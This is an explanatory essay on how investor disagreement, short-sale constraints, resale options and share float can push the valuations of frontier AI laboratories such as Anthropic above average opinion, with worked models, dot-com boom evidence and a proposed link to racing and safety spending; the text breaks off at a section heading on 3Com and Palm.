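# Investor disagreement, the valuation of AI companies and the incentive to invest in safety

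## What does it mean for optimists to set a company's price?

When investors disagree about what a company is worth, and those who think it overpriced cannot easily bet against it, its share price reflects the views of the most optimistic investors rather than the average view. The economist Edward Miller made this argument in 1977, and finance researchers have since tested and extended it. It matters for artificial intelligence because of how frontier laboratories are funded. These companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (which belongs to Alphabet), train the most capable general AI models, which takes enormous amounts of computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI have bought much of theirs with investors' money, and the terms on which they can raise more depend on the price investors put on them. If optimists alone set that price, their optimism may also affect how fast the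 laboratories build and how careful they are.

### Valuations, listings and bets against a share

A company's valuation usually means the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. While the company is private, that price comes from a funding round, in which a limited group of investors negotiates to buy newly issued shares. If they pay $10 billion for shares that make up 5% of the company, newspapers will report a valuation of $200 billion, although nobody has offered that much for the whole company. *Anthropic's $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX* (O'Brien, 2026) reported such a figure in February 2026, when Anthropic was still private. An investor who thought $380 billion absurd could decline to take part, but that refusal did not affect the price as long as others filled the round.

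A stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), lets anyone buy a company's shares, and the price then moves with every trade. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The first trade was at $111.50, and within days the shares had fallen to $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

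Few of a newly listed company's shares are free to trade. These shares, called the float, exclude those that insiders hold or that are under a lock-up, a period after the listing when insiders may not sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that Anthropic's filing of 10 November proposed to sell 825 million shares. At $83 each, those shares would be worth about $68 billion, a little under 5% of the company's valuation. Insiders had billions more under lock-up.

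A listing also lets investors bet that the share price will fall. In a short sale, an investor borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less. Someone who sells a borrowed share for $100 and buys it back at $60 keeps $40, minus the lender's fee. If the share rises to $250, the loss is $150, and there is no limit to how large the loss can grow. Daniel, Klos and Rottke (2023), in *Optimists, pessimists and stock prices*, describe other difficulties. The short seller has to find a willing lender and post collateral, and the lender can demand the share back at any time. The fee in the United States is usually about a quarter of one per cent of the share's value per year, but it can exceed 1,000% for the scarcest shares. Miller adds, in a chapter of Fabozzi's *Short Selling* (2004), that most institutions may not sell short at all and that most individuals are afraid to. Anything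 that makes short selling impossible, costly or risky is called a short-sale constraint. Selling a private company's shares short is nearly impossible because there is hardly anyone to borrow them from.

None of this yet says what a share ought to cost. In course notes on valuation, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, separates intrinsic valuation, which works from the cash a business will generate and the risk in it, from pricing, which looks at what others are paying for similar assets. The theory of disagreement needs the intrinsic kind. Werner (2026), in *Understanding Speculative Bubbles*, defines an investor's fundamental value as what that investor would pay for a share if obliged to hold it forever. For an investor *i* who does not mind risk, it is a discounted sum of expected payments:

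V(i) = β·E(i)[d₁] + β²·E(i)[d₂] + β³·E(i)[d₃] + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the payments to the shareholder in each future year, β is a number slightly below 1 that makes later money count for less, and E(i) means "as investor *i* expects it". Fundamental value therefore depends on the investor's beliefs, so there is no single value on which the market could agree.

### What investors in a frontier laboratory disagree about

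The different V(i) are close together for an electricity company but very far apart for a frontier laboratory, mostly because nearly all the laboratory's payments lie years ahead and small differences in assumed growth compound. The research firm New Constructs, whose report Dina (2026) covered in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*, valued Anthropic at $144 billion if revenue grows by 20% a year from 2028, and at $1.1 trillion if it grows by 36%. The firm calculated that revenue would have to grow by 56% a year until 2035 to justify $2 trillion. Over those eight years, 20% growth multiplies revenue by about 4, 36% by about 12 and 56% by about 35.

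Damodaran's valuation was $1.48 trillion, assuming revenue near $1 trillion in ten years, but his own cases for 2036 ranged from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). At the other extreme, Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, gives a figure under $1 billion without using a model, arguing that nobody can forecast the inputs and that they matter far more than the mathematics. The figure is partly a provocation, but the complaint behind it is fair and explains why more careful arithmetic does not bring the estimates closer together.

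Investors can disagree about margins as much as about growth. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) read the company's filing twice, once as an optimist and once as a pessimist. The optimist sees quarterly computing costs that have fallen from more than 250% of revenue to 48%, and an operating profit in the latest quarter. The pessimist sees an operating loss of over $8 billion in the first half of 2026, not counting a large non-cash charge, and hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. Investors can also disagree about which companies will win. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, but growth slowed in the third quarter as OpenAI gained market share, computing capacity ran short and some customers moved to cheaper open-source models.

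Investors also disagree about two things more specific to this industry. The first is how soon AI will automate AI research. Investors who expect models to do most of the work of designing their successors within a few years may expect the leading laboratory to extend its lead, while those who think this is far off see a fast-growing software business with very high costs. The second is the chance of disaster or strict regulation. Dina notes that investors reading Anthropic's prospectus have to put a price on an AI that could go rogue. A catastrophe, or a law that stops a product from going on sale, would reduce every later term in the sum, and past accounts give little help in estimating how likely either is.

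### Miller's argument

*Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (Arbuzov, Bei and Shvets, 2026) restates the 1977 model. There are N shares, and each investor has enough money for only one, so the N investors with the highest valuations become the owners. The least optimistic of these owners, the marginal holder, sets the price, because at any higher price that investor would drop out and a share would go unsold. Investors with lower valuations have no effect on the price, however many there are or however low their valuations. Miller's later chapter compares this to the art market. If a hundred originals of a Picasso print exist, the fact that most people would not hang one on their wall does not affect the price.

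Suppose investors' valuations of a hypothetical AI laboratory are spread evenly from $0.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion, with an average of $1.5 trillion. Each investor can buy the same number of shares, and nobody can sell short. If one investor in ten is enough to hold the whole float, the owners are the most optimistic tenth, whose valuations run from $2.3 trillion to $2.5 trillion. The least optimistic owner's valuation sets the price at $2.3 trillion, over 50% above the average. If the float is so large that half of all investors must hold it, the least optimistic owner is the investor in the middle, and the price equals the average of $1.5 trillion.

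Now let the disagreement widen, so that valuations run from nothing to $3 trillion. The average has not moved. Yet with the small float the price rises to $2.7 trillion, because the top tenth is now more hopeful than before and the new pessimists at the bottom do not count. In general, if valuations run evenly from L to H and a fraction f of investors must hold the float,

price = average + (½ − f) × (H − L).

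| Share of investors needed to hold the float | Valuations from $0.5tn to $2.5tn | Valuations from $0 to $3tn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.3tn | $2.7tn |
| 50% | $1.5tn | $1.5tn |
| 70% | $1.1tn | $0.9tn |

The bottom row is easy to overlook. Disagreement raises the price only while a minority can hold all the shares. Once the company needs a majority of investors, wider disagreement pushes the price down. At the other extreme, as f shrinks towards zero, the price approaches H, the valuation of the single most hopeful investor. Werner's model gives this result directly, because in it the most hopeful investors have the means to buy everything on offer. (If they also expect to resell to someone still more hopeful later, the price can go higher than H.)

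Short selling lowers the price by raising f. The buyer of a borrowed share owns it like any other, and the lender still behaves like an owner too, so in Miller's account the short seller has in effect created a new share. In the example with the small float, suppose pessimists short as many shares as the float contains. Investors must now hold twice as many shares, which takes the most optimistic fifth of them, and the price falls from $2.3 trillion to $2.1 trillion. If every investor who thinks the share overpriced could short as many shares as each optimist buys, the price would settle at $1.4 trillion. At that price, 55% of investors would own shares and 45% would be short, and the difference would be the float. This price is near the average opinion, which is roughly where Daniel and colleagues say it ends up when short selling is free and unrestricted. The end of a lock-up also lowers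 the price. If it triples the float, the price in the example falls from $2.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion without anyone changing their mind about the company.

In practice, short sellers seldom add much to the supply of shares. Miller's chapter in Fabozzi cites a count of American listed companies in 1993. Short sellers had sold 0.82% of the median company's shares, and the figure reached about 13% or more only for the most heavily shorted 1% of companies. These figures are old, but they show how far an ordinary market can be from one in which pessimists affect prices as much as optimists do.

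### What the argument takes for granted

Miller thought that a minority of investors could usually hold a company's shares, and the arithmetic supports this for small companies. His chapter takes a company worth $1 billion, which 100,000 investors can own with $10,000 each. A company worth $1.5 trillion would need 150 million such investors. Institutions can invest far more than $10,000, but a frontier laboratory is large enough that optimists could run short of money. The float therefore matters a great deal, because buying less than 5% of a $1.5 trillion company would take only about seven million of Miller's small investors.

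The argument also assumes that people keep disagreeing after they see what others think, and there is decent evidence that they do. Daniel and colleagues describe classroom experiments in which economics doctoral students guessed the number of jellybeans in a jar, saw one another's guesses and guessed again. The spread of guesses narrowed only slightly, and most students kept to their own view.

This stubbornness matters because optimists who reasoned carefully would allow for how they came to own their shares. Under Miller's conditions, the owners are the investors with the highest estimates, and the highest of many honest estimates is usually too high. Arbuzov and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. If n bidders make errors that are equally likely to fall anywhere between −σ and +σ, the highest bid exceeds the true value by σ(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With nine bidders and errors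 of up to 20% either way, that is 16%, even though no bidder is biased. An investor who understood this would bid less, and if all did, much of the premium would vanish. Miller's argument therefore holds only if optimists don't make this correction or don't believe it applies to them. The second seems quite likely with AI. Someone who holds shares because of a worked-out view about automated research will tend to attribute their higher estimate to other people's failure to see what is coming, rather than to chance error.

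A price that optimists set is not necessarily wrong either. It is above the average opinion, which makes it too high only if the average is about right, as averages often are. Daniel and colleagues recall the 787 people who guessed the weight of an ox at an English livestock show more than a century ago. Their mean guess, 1,197 pounds, was exactly correct, while only 5% of them guessed more than 1,293 pounds, which was 8% too heavy. But people at a livestock show have seen many oxen, whereas nobody has seen a company automate AI research, and the optimists may be better informed about that.

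Arbuzov and colleagues report that decades of research have not settled whether share prices behave as Miller predicted. Some researchers find that shares with much disagreement are expensive and later do badly. Others treat disagreement as a sign of risk, for which investors demand a lower price, and so expect such shares to do well. Part of the confusion may come from tests that looked at disagreement alone. Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu, in *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* (2006), looked at disagreement and short-sale constraints together. As the argument implies, they found significant overvaluation where a share had both, and no systematic overvaluation where either was missing. Wide disagreement about a laboratory is therefore not enough to show that optimists set its price.

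### From disagreement to safety

For investor disagreement to affect AI safety, four things have to happen. Disagreement has to raise a laboratory's price. The higher price has to lead the laboratory to spend more, chiefly on computing power. That spending has to push laboratories into racing, which means giving up caution or testing to reach a capability before rivals do. Finally, racing has to reduce safety investment, which includes the money, staff and computing power used to make models safe and the time releases are delayed for that purpose. Each step needs its own evidence, since a laboratory could be badly overpriced and still spend no more than it otherwise would.

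## How can a price exceed what every investor thinks the company is worth?

A share's price can exceed what every investor thinks it is worth because buyers may pay extra for the chance to resell it. An investor who thinks a share is worth $100 may sensibly pay $110 for it if someone else is likely to offer $130 next year. Economists call the value of this opportunity the resale option. If it lifts the price above every investor's estimate of the share's fundamental value, the excess over the highest estimate is the speculative premium. Miller's argument leaves out resale, so nobody in it pays more for a share than they think it is worth to own, and the price cannot exceed the most optimistic investor's valuation.

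John Maynard Keynes wrote about this kind of buying in the 1930s, and Harrison and Kreps (1978) modeled it in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*. They define investors as speculating when the right to resell a share makes them willing to pay more for it. The investors in the model all know the same facts about the company and make no arithmetic mistakes, but they disagree about how likely different outcomes are.

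### The pricing rule

Werner states the rule that sets the price in such a market. Suppose that investors do not mind risk, that nobody can sell short, and that each group of like-minded investors has enough money to buy every share. Then

p(t) = the highest, among all investors *i*, of β·E(i)[p(t+1) + d(t+1)]

Here p(t) is today's price, p(t+1) and d(t+1) are next year's price and dividend, and β and E(i) mean the same as in the formula for fundamental value. Each investor adds the dividend and resale price they expect next year and discounts the total. The price equals the highest of these discounted totals, because at any lower price the most optimistic group would want more shares than exist, and at any higher price nobody would want to own them.

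This price is at least as high as every investor's estimate of the company's fundamental value, because any investor can buy and never sell. But it can be higher than all of those estimates, because next year's price depends on whoever is most optimistic then, and that may be a different investor.

### A worked example

Harrison and Kreps imagine a company whose annual dividend is either $1 per share or nothing. Two groups of investors agree that only the latest dividend helps predict the next one, but disagree about how.

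| | Chance of a dividend next year if there was none this year | Chance of a dividend next year if there was one this year |
|---|---|---|
| Group one | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Group two | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Group two thinks that dividends come in runs, while group one thinks that a dividend makes another one less likely. The discount factor β is 0.75.

Start with the fundamental values. Let V(0) be the value of a share after a year without a dividend and V(1) its value after a year with one. For group one,

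V(0) = 0.75 × [½·V(0) + ½·(1 + V(1))]

V(1) = 0.75 × [⅔·V(0) + ⅓·(1 + V(1))]

The solution is V(0) = 4/3 and V(1) = 11/9, or $1.33 and $1.22. The same calculation for group two gives 16/11 and 21/11, or $1.45 and $1.91. Group two values the share more highly in both states, so one might expect it to always own all the shares, at prices equal to those values.

Those prices would not last. After a year without a dividend, a member of group one could buy a share for $1.45, wait for the first dividend, collect the $1 and sell to group two for $1.91. Group one sees an even chance of a dividend each year, so to its members this plan is worth (0.375 + 0.375² + …) × $2.91, which comes to $1.75. They will therefore bid the price up to $1.75. Group two can now make a plan of its own. After a dividend, its members can hold the share while the run lasts and sell to group one for $1.75 when it ends, which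 makes the share worth $2.03 to them instead of $1.91. That higher price raises group one's bid to $1.82, which in turn raises group two's to $2.07. Each round adds only about a quarter as much as the one before, and the prices settle at 24/13 and 27/13, or $1.85 and $2.08. (Harrison and Kreps print the second figure as 2.04, which is a slip.)

These prices satisfy the pricing rule. After a year without a dividend, group one would pay 0.75 × [½ × 1.85 + ½ × (1 + 2.08)] = $1.85. After a year with one, group two would pay 0.75 × [¼ × 1.85 + ¾ × (1 + 2.08)] = $2.08. In each case the other group would pay only $1.69.

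| This year's dividend | Value if held forever: group one | Value if held forever: group two | Most it would pay, with resale: group one | Most it would pay, with resale: group two | Price | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 | $1.69 | $1.85 | Group one |
| $1 | $1.22 | $1.91 | $1.69 | $2.08 | $2.08 | Group two |

The price is 27% above the highest fundamental value after a year without a dividend, and 9% above it after a year with one. After a year without a dividend, group one owns the share, even though group two puts a higher fundamental value on it. Group one's members pay $1.85 for a share they would value at $1.33 if they could never resell it. They buy because they see an even chance of a dividend next year, which they know group two will take as a sign of more to come. When the dividend arrives they sell, believing that group two is overpaying. Whichever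 group doesn't own the share thinks it is too expensive and would sell it short if it could.

The price also equals the share's fundamental value to an imaginary investor who always takes the more hopeful view, putting the chance of a dividend at 1/2 after a year without one and at 3/4 after a year with one. This investor would pay $1.85 in the first case and $2.08 in the second to hold the share forever. Neither group holds both beliefs about the dividend, and Werner calls the combination the market belief.

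The gap can be much larger than 27%. Caballero's 2026 MIT lecture *Bubbles and Speculation* works through a case in which new optimists enter the market every year. They expect the dividend, a, to grow by a fraction Δ in the coming year and then, on average, to stay flat. At an interest rate r, the share is worth a(1 + Δ)/r to them if they keep it. But they expect to sell it to next year's optimists, who will be just as hopeful about the year after, so the price is a(1 + Δ)/(r − Δ). That is the textbook value of a company whose dividend grows at the rate Δ forever, even though nobody in the model expects more than one year of growth. With an interest rate of 5% and Δ at 2%, the price is 67% above what the most hopeful investor would pay to keep the share, and with Δ at 4% it is five times that amount. The result depends on new optimists arriving every year without end, so these figures show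 how far the mechanism could go and are not estimates for any real company.

### The most optimistic investor has to be able to change

Werner gives a general condition, which he calls valuation switching, for a speculative premium. It holds when no single investor has the highest fundamental value in every future circumstance. Today's price is then above every investor's fundamental value.

To prove this, suppose that the price equalled the fundamental value that one investor, Ana, places on the share. Then Ana could never expect to gain from reselling, so the price would have to equal her fundamental value in every later circumstance too. But by assumption, another investor, Ben, values the share more than Ana does in at least one of those circumstances. The price cannot be below Ben's value, so it must then be above Ana's, which contradicts the starting point.

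Another of Werner's examples shows that the price can exceed every investor's valuation even when investors agree on the long-run frequency of dividends. One investor thinks there is a 3/4 chance that a year with a dividend will be followed by a year without one, and vice versa. The other thinks there is a 3/4 chance that next year will be the same as this year. Both therefore expect dividends in half of all years over the long run. With a discount factor of 0.9, their fundamental values lie between $4.09 and $4.91, yet the price is always $6.75.

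Valuation switching guarantees a premium, but a premium can also arise without it. In Harrison and Kreps's example, group two puts the higher fundamental value on the shares in both states, yet there is still a premium because the group that expects more from the coming year, including the resale price, changes with the state. If the same investors were always the most optimistic about the coming year, they would never sell, the resale option would be worthless, and the price would equal their fundamental value. Shares in a frontier laboratory owned by unwavering believers could therefore be expensive for Miller's reason and carry no speculative premium. The premium requires something more like two groups, one excited by new models and the other by quarterly accounts, with the shares passing between them.

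In Werner's model, any premium must also exist from the first sale of the shares, because anyone who foresaw a premium next year would already pay more this year. The premium can disappear later. If so, investors in a private funding round who expect to sell to eager buyers after a listing should bid up the price of the round. This reasoning assumes that investors agree on what the price would be in every future circumstance and disagree only about how likely each circumstance is, an assumption Harrison and Kreps themselves call heroic. Prices often surprise real investors, so in practice a premium could well appear late.

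### Why the most optimistic investor might change

The two groups in the example hold their views for no stated reason and never revise them. Later economists replaced these fixed beliefs with more plausible ones.

Morris (1995), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, considers investors who use a newly listed company's record to estimate the probability that it pays a $1 dividend in any given year. This probability is unknown but the same every year. Statisticians have proposed several standard starting assumptions for someone who knows nothing about such a probability, and Morris gives two investors different ones. After *s* dividends in *t* years, one investor estimates the probability at (s + 1)/(t + 2) and the other at (s + ½)/(t + 1). Before any dividends, both estimate 1/2. If the company pays a dividend in the first year, their estimates become 2/3 and 3/4. If it doesn't,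 they become 1/3 and 1/4. The second investor reacts more strongly to the record, so is more optimistic than the first after good years and more pessimistic after bad ones.

That small difference is enough to create a premium. At an interest rate of 5%, both investors think on the first day that the share is worth $10, but it sells for $10.80. Because they agree on its value that day, Miller's argument implies no overpricing, and the entire 8% premium comes from the resale option.

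The more optimistic of two investors may not remain so. In another of Morris's examples, one investor thinks the probability of a dividend is equally likely to be 1/5 or 4/5, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 1/5 or 3/5. The first starts out more optimistic, but after three dividends in six years, the first investor's estimate is 0.50 and the second's is 0.51, because a middling record fits 3/5 much better than 4/5. Something similar could happen with AI companies. After a few merely good years, someone who expected either a transformation of the economy or a flop may value them less than someone who expected solid growth.

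As the record lengthens, investors' estimates converge on the true probability and the premium fades. Morris connects this with Jay Ritter's 1991 figures, in which new listings did 17% worse than the market on average over their first three years. The initial overpricing ranged from 34% for companies less than a year old to 4% for those more than twenty years old. This pattern fits the model, but it would also fit Miller's simpler argument, in which overpricing fades as opinions converge and investors don't consider resale. Werner shows that the premium can exist even if some investors know the true probability, as long as others are still learning, because the learners will sometimes be too optimistic and the informed investors can sell to them.

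*Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2002) attributes the disagreement to overconfidence, the belief that one's own information is more accurate than it is. Two groups of investors see the same two sources of news, but each group trusts a different source too much. Suppose the first group overtrusts test results for new models and the second overtrusts sales figures. A strong test result makes the first group more optimistic than the second, and a strong sales report may reverse that a month later. An owner sells when the other group becomes sufficiently more optimistic. The buyer gets the same option to resell and pays for it, so the share price includes the value of a long chain of possible resales.

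If trading costs nothing, owners sell as soon as the other group becomes even slightly more hopeful. Each sale earns almost nothing, but sales are so frequent that the option to resell is still valuable. The premium therefore comes with heavy trading. It also makes the price more volatile, because it grows and shrinks with the disagreement, adding to the price movements caused by news about the business. More overconfidence and more uncertainty about the business both make the premium larger. Extra information can also make it larger if the groups interpret that information differently.

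Taxing trades would do little to lower the price. Scheinkman and Xiong calculate that a tax of more than 1% would shrink the premium by only about a tenth, although even a small tax cuts trading sharply. Owners respond by waiting for a wider gap in opinion, so they sell less often but gain more from each sale. The published version, *Overconfidence and speculative bubbles* (2003), reaches the same conclusion.

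The model also implies that a subsidiary can be worth more on the stock market than the company that owns it. This can happen when a parent owns two businesses whose fortunes move in exactly opposite directions, because investors then have no reason to disagree about the parent's value but may disagree a great deal about each business. Similarly, disagreement about Google DeepMind should raise Alphabet's price by a smaller percentage than disagreement about Anthropic raises Anthropic's, because Alphabet also owns a huge advertising business.

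### Why a larger float shrinks the premium

All these models assume that each group can afford to buy every share. That is a strong assumption for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and the price depends heavily on it. QuantEcon's *Asset Pricing III*, an online lecture on Harrison and Kreps's example, also covers the case where neither group can afford all the shares. Both groups must then own some, and the less hopeful group's expectation sets the price because the more hopeful group runs out of money. In both states of the example, the less hopeful group puts the chance of a dividend at 1/3, so the price solves p = 0.75 × (p + ⅓) and is $1.00. That is below even the lowest fundamental value, $1.22. The possibility of resale lowers the price in this case because owners expect to sell at a price set by the less hopeful group.

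Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (2006), study the ground between these extremes. Their investors dislike risk, so the more shares a group has to hold, the bigger the discount it demands. Two groups start with the same opinion and then interpret the same news differently. If the resulting gap in opinion is small, both groups go on owning shares and the price reflects the average view. If the gap is wider than a certain hurdle, the more hopeful group buys out the other and the price reflects its view alone. The hurdle is

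k = Q / (η·τ)

where Q is the float, η is the amount of risk that each group is willing to bear, and τ measures how certain investors feel about their forecasts. A larger float raises the hurdle. Resale is profitable only when the gap in opinion exceeds it, so today's premium is the average excess of the future gap over k, counting zero whenever the gap falls short:

premium = σ·φ(k/σ) − k·N(−k/σ)

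In this formula, σ is the typical size of the future gap in opinion, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and N is the area under the curve to the left of that point. It has the same form as the formula for the price of a call option, a contract that pays off only if the share price rises above a set level.

| Hurdle k, as a multiple of σ | Premium, as a multiple of σ |
|---|---|
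| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.01 |

If doubling the float moves the hurdle from 0.5 to 1, more than half of the premium disappears. If the float quadruples, almost none of the premium remains. The end of Anthropic's lock-ups could increase its float by far more than that. But k depends on the float relative to how much risk investors will bear, so if new investors arrive as fast as new shares, the hurdle and the premium stay the same.

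A larger float also weakens Miller's effect, as the earlier example showed.

The model also explains why a share might fall on the day a lock-up ends, even though everyone knows the date in advance and should already have allowed for the extra shares. In Hong and colleagues' account, each group of investors considers itself well informed, knows that insiders are well informed, and concludes that insiders must agree with it. Each group therefore expects the insiders to buy too and share its risk, so it takes more risk before the lock-up ends, which increases the premium. When the lock-up ends, the insiders turn out to be less hopeful than the optimists had assumed. They sell more than investors expected, and the price falls.

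### Predictions that can be tested

Nobody can observe the premium, because that would require knowing every investor's estimate of the company's fundamental value. But the models also predict things that can be observed, and some of these predictions distinguish the resale option from Miller's argument.

| Prediction | Reason | Does Miller's argument alone imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares change hands unusually often | Owners sell when another group becomes more hopeful | No |
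| The price moves more than news about the business would justify | The premium changes with the amount of disagreement | No |
| Short-sale constraints bind | Pessimists want to bet against the share and cannot, or find it too costly | Yes |
| The price falls when a lock-up ends, although the date was known | Insiders sell more than investors expected | Only if investors fail to allow for the date |
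| Trading and volatility decline as the float grows | One group is less likely to buy out the other | No |
| Overpricing fades as the company builds a record | Opinions converge | Yes |

High turnover is the most useful sign that a price exceeds every investor's valuation, because Miller's optimists could buy their shares and keep them for decades. It is not conclusive, because people also trade to reduce risk or raise cash. Low turnover would not rule out overpricing either. Hong and colleagues note that if opinions differ enormously and the float is tiny, the optimists hold all the shares and there is little trading. A somewhat larger float can then increase turnover, although the usual prediction is a decrease.

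The number of borrowed shares is also an ambiguous measure of short-sale constraints. A small number might mean that pessimists cannot borrow shares or that there are hardly any pessimists. The lending fee helps to distinguish these cases, since a high fee shows that people want to bet against the share and that doing so is expensive.

### A test in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can set the odds and work out what a reasonable person should think an asset is worth. Palfrey and Wang (2012) tested the resale option directly this way in *Speculative Overpricing in Asset Markets With Information Flows*. According to their instructions, they flipped a coin before trading began. Each unit of the asset would pay 100 experimental dollars at the end if the coin landed heads and 20 if it landed tails, so it was worth 60 on average before any news. Subjects traded in eleven 50-second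 periods while imperfect signals gradually revealed how the coin had landed. Everyone saw the same signals, so any disagreement came from how strongly people reacted to them.

In Palfrey and Wang's experiment, prices rose above even the most optimistic belief about the asset's value, as the theory predicts. This happened both in incomplete markets and in complete ones, where traders can buy claims on every possible outcome. Harrison and Kreps had ruled out a premium only in markets that are complete and also free of trading restrictions. Giving pessimists something to buy does not seem to be enough by itself to bring the price down. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism can work among people trading for real money. But we cannot infer from it how large the premium would be on a stock exchange, where stakes are much higher, short selling is possible at a cost, and nobody knows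 the odds.

Overpricing in a laboratory can have other causes. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, built markets in which every trader was an AI language model and short selling was forbidden. Each share paid 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, and the interest rate was 5%, so a share was worth 14. The traders knew the odds, so they had no reason to disagree about that value. Bubbles formed anyway, and during them the models wrote about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Trading was heavier when their price forecasts differed more. Traders can therefore trade heavily at excessive prices even when they disagree only about what others will pay.

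### Why don't the investors learn?

The usual objection is that the investors in these models are too stubborn. In Harrison and Kreps's example, group one expects a dividend year to be followed by another about seven times in twenty, while group two expects fifteen in twenty. A few decades of records would show who was right, but both groups are certain of their odds and ignore the evidence. Like Miller's optimists, they stick to their own estimates even when outnumbered. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in 1982 that if rational people differ only because they have seen different information, they will not trade on it, since each side would treat the other's offer as a warning. Without that trading, the premium would disappear too.

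Morris accepts that people learn but argues that learning takes time. His investors use all the evidence correctly, and the premium still lasts for as long as the record is short. He also denies that investors should change their minds because most others disagree with them. In his example, the investors have the same information but started from different, equally reasonable positions of ignorance. An investor would defer to another only if they thought the other knew something about how such companies usually turn out. That is plausible for the thousandth restaurant chain to go public, but much less plausible for a company doing something new.

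Scheinkman and Xiong concede that their investors could work out how reliable each stream of news is but fail to do so. They argue that people do behave this way, citing psychological experiments in which even experts overestimate how precise their knowledge is. The premium therefore depends on investors being overconfident, which is a well-documented human failing.

Other economists have tried to show that disagreement can survive a great deal of evidence. Wu and Guo (2003), in *Speculative trading with rational beliefs and endogenous uncertainty*, describe investors whose beliefs differ even though each is compatible with ample data. Werner reports a version of Harrison and Kreps's example in which the premium remains even though the investors share the same beliefs, which are a range of possible probabilities instead of one number.

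The replies work better for some companies than for others. Werner shows that if every investor's starting beliefs allow for the truth, the premium disappears in the long run, although trading may continue. A premium on an electricity company with a century of accounts would therefore be hard to explain. Investors can also learn fairly quickly about a frontier laboratory's revenue, which it reports every quarter. But they have no earlier cases from which to learn the odds that AI will soon automate AI research, so they could reasonably go on disagreeing about that until it happens or plainly fails to.

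## What did the dot-com boom show about short selling and share supply?

The internet share boom of the late 1990s is the best-documented test of these predictions. Hundreds of young companies listed in the United States within about two years, most with small floats and hardly any track record. Their lock-ups then ended in quick succession.

### Internet shares from 1998 to 2000

*DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) studied 400 companies that Morgan Stanley classed as purely internet businesses. An equally weighted index of their shares, set at 100 at the end of 1997, reached 200 in November 1998, 830 a year later and 1,030 on 1 March 2000. Two months later it was at 430, and by the end of 2000 it had lost all its gains from the boom. Near the peak, these companies made up 6% of the value of all American public companies and 20% of the trading.

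A rise and fall of this size does not prove that the shares were overpriced, since investors may have received good news and then bad. So the 2001 draft of Ofek and Richardson's paper works out what buyers had to believe. Suppose that every internet company already earned the profit margins of its older counterparts, although most were losing money. The sector's shares would still have cost 605 times its earnings. For that ratio to come down to 20 over ten years,

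605 = 20 × [(1 + g)/(1 + r)]¹⁰

where g is the yearly growth in earnings and r is the yearly return that investors require. Even if investors required no return at all, earnings would have had to grow by 40.6% a year. Between 1951 and 1998, only about one company in fifty managed more than 31% a year for a decade, and here a whole sector had to do better. Some economists still defend these prices as a reasonable response to great uncertainty about growth, but the required growth is hard to square with the average investor's view of anything.

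Ofek and Richardson then compared internet companies with nearly 4,000 others. The figures below are medians, except for the interest rates, which are means, and the option figures, which are proportions of all the pairs checked.

| Early 2000 | Internet companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of shares traded per day | 1.25% | 0.34% |
| Daily volatility of the share price | 7.3% | 3.0% |
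| Proportion of shares sold short | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Interest that short sellers earned on their deposits | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Option pairs showing an overpriced share | 36% | 24% |
| Proportion of shares held by institutions | 26% | 40% |

The resale models predict the boom's heavy trading and volatile prices, but Miller's argument does not. The heavy trading is even more striking because insiders could not yet sell much of the stock.

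A short seller leaves the proceeds of the sale with the lender as a deposit, and the lender pays less interest on it when the share is hard to borrow. Judged by these interest rates, 46% of internet shares were as hard to borrow as the scarcest tenth of all shares. Yet the rate on internet shares was on average only about one percentage point a year lower than on other shares, which would hardly deter someone who expected the price to halve. Ofek and Richardson therefore read the low rates as a sign that lenders were running out of shares, not as the full cost of a short sale.

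The option figures rest on a rule called put-call parity. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put option is the right to sell it at a fixed price. Someone who buys a call and sells a put, both at $55 and with the same expiry date, will end up buying the share for $55 whatever happens. If the share is worth more than $55, they use the call. If it is worth less, the owner of the put makes them buy. Together with enough cash today to have $55 on that date, the two options are as good as the share itself, provided it pays no dividends. So the two should cost the same:

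share price = call price − put price + today's value of the fixed price

If a share costs more than an equivalent position in options, a trader can profit by selling the share and buying the equivalent. A trader who does not own the share must sell it short, so a lasting gap in price suggests that short selling is difficult. It also means that somebody is paying more for the share than the equivalent costs.

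Ofek and Richardson suspect that the optimists were mostly amateurs, because institutions held less of these companies than of others. They also found that the median first-day gain was 125% when large trades (10,000 shares or more, usually between institutions) made up an unusually small part of the day's trading, and 27% when they made up a larger part. The price rise may partly explain the lack of large trades, since 10,000 shares cost far more once the price has doubled. But new buyers could arrive suddenly. In December 1999 the technology company Andover.net held an auction open to all investors, which would have sold every share on offer at $24. The company charged $18, and the price jumped to $63.38 on the first day of trading.

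### 3Com and Palm

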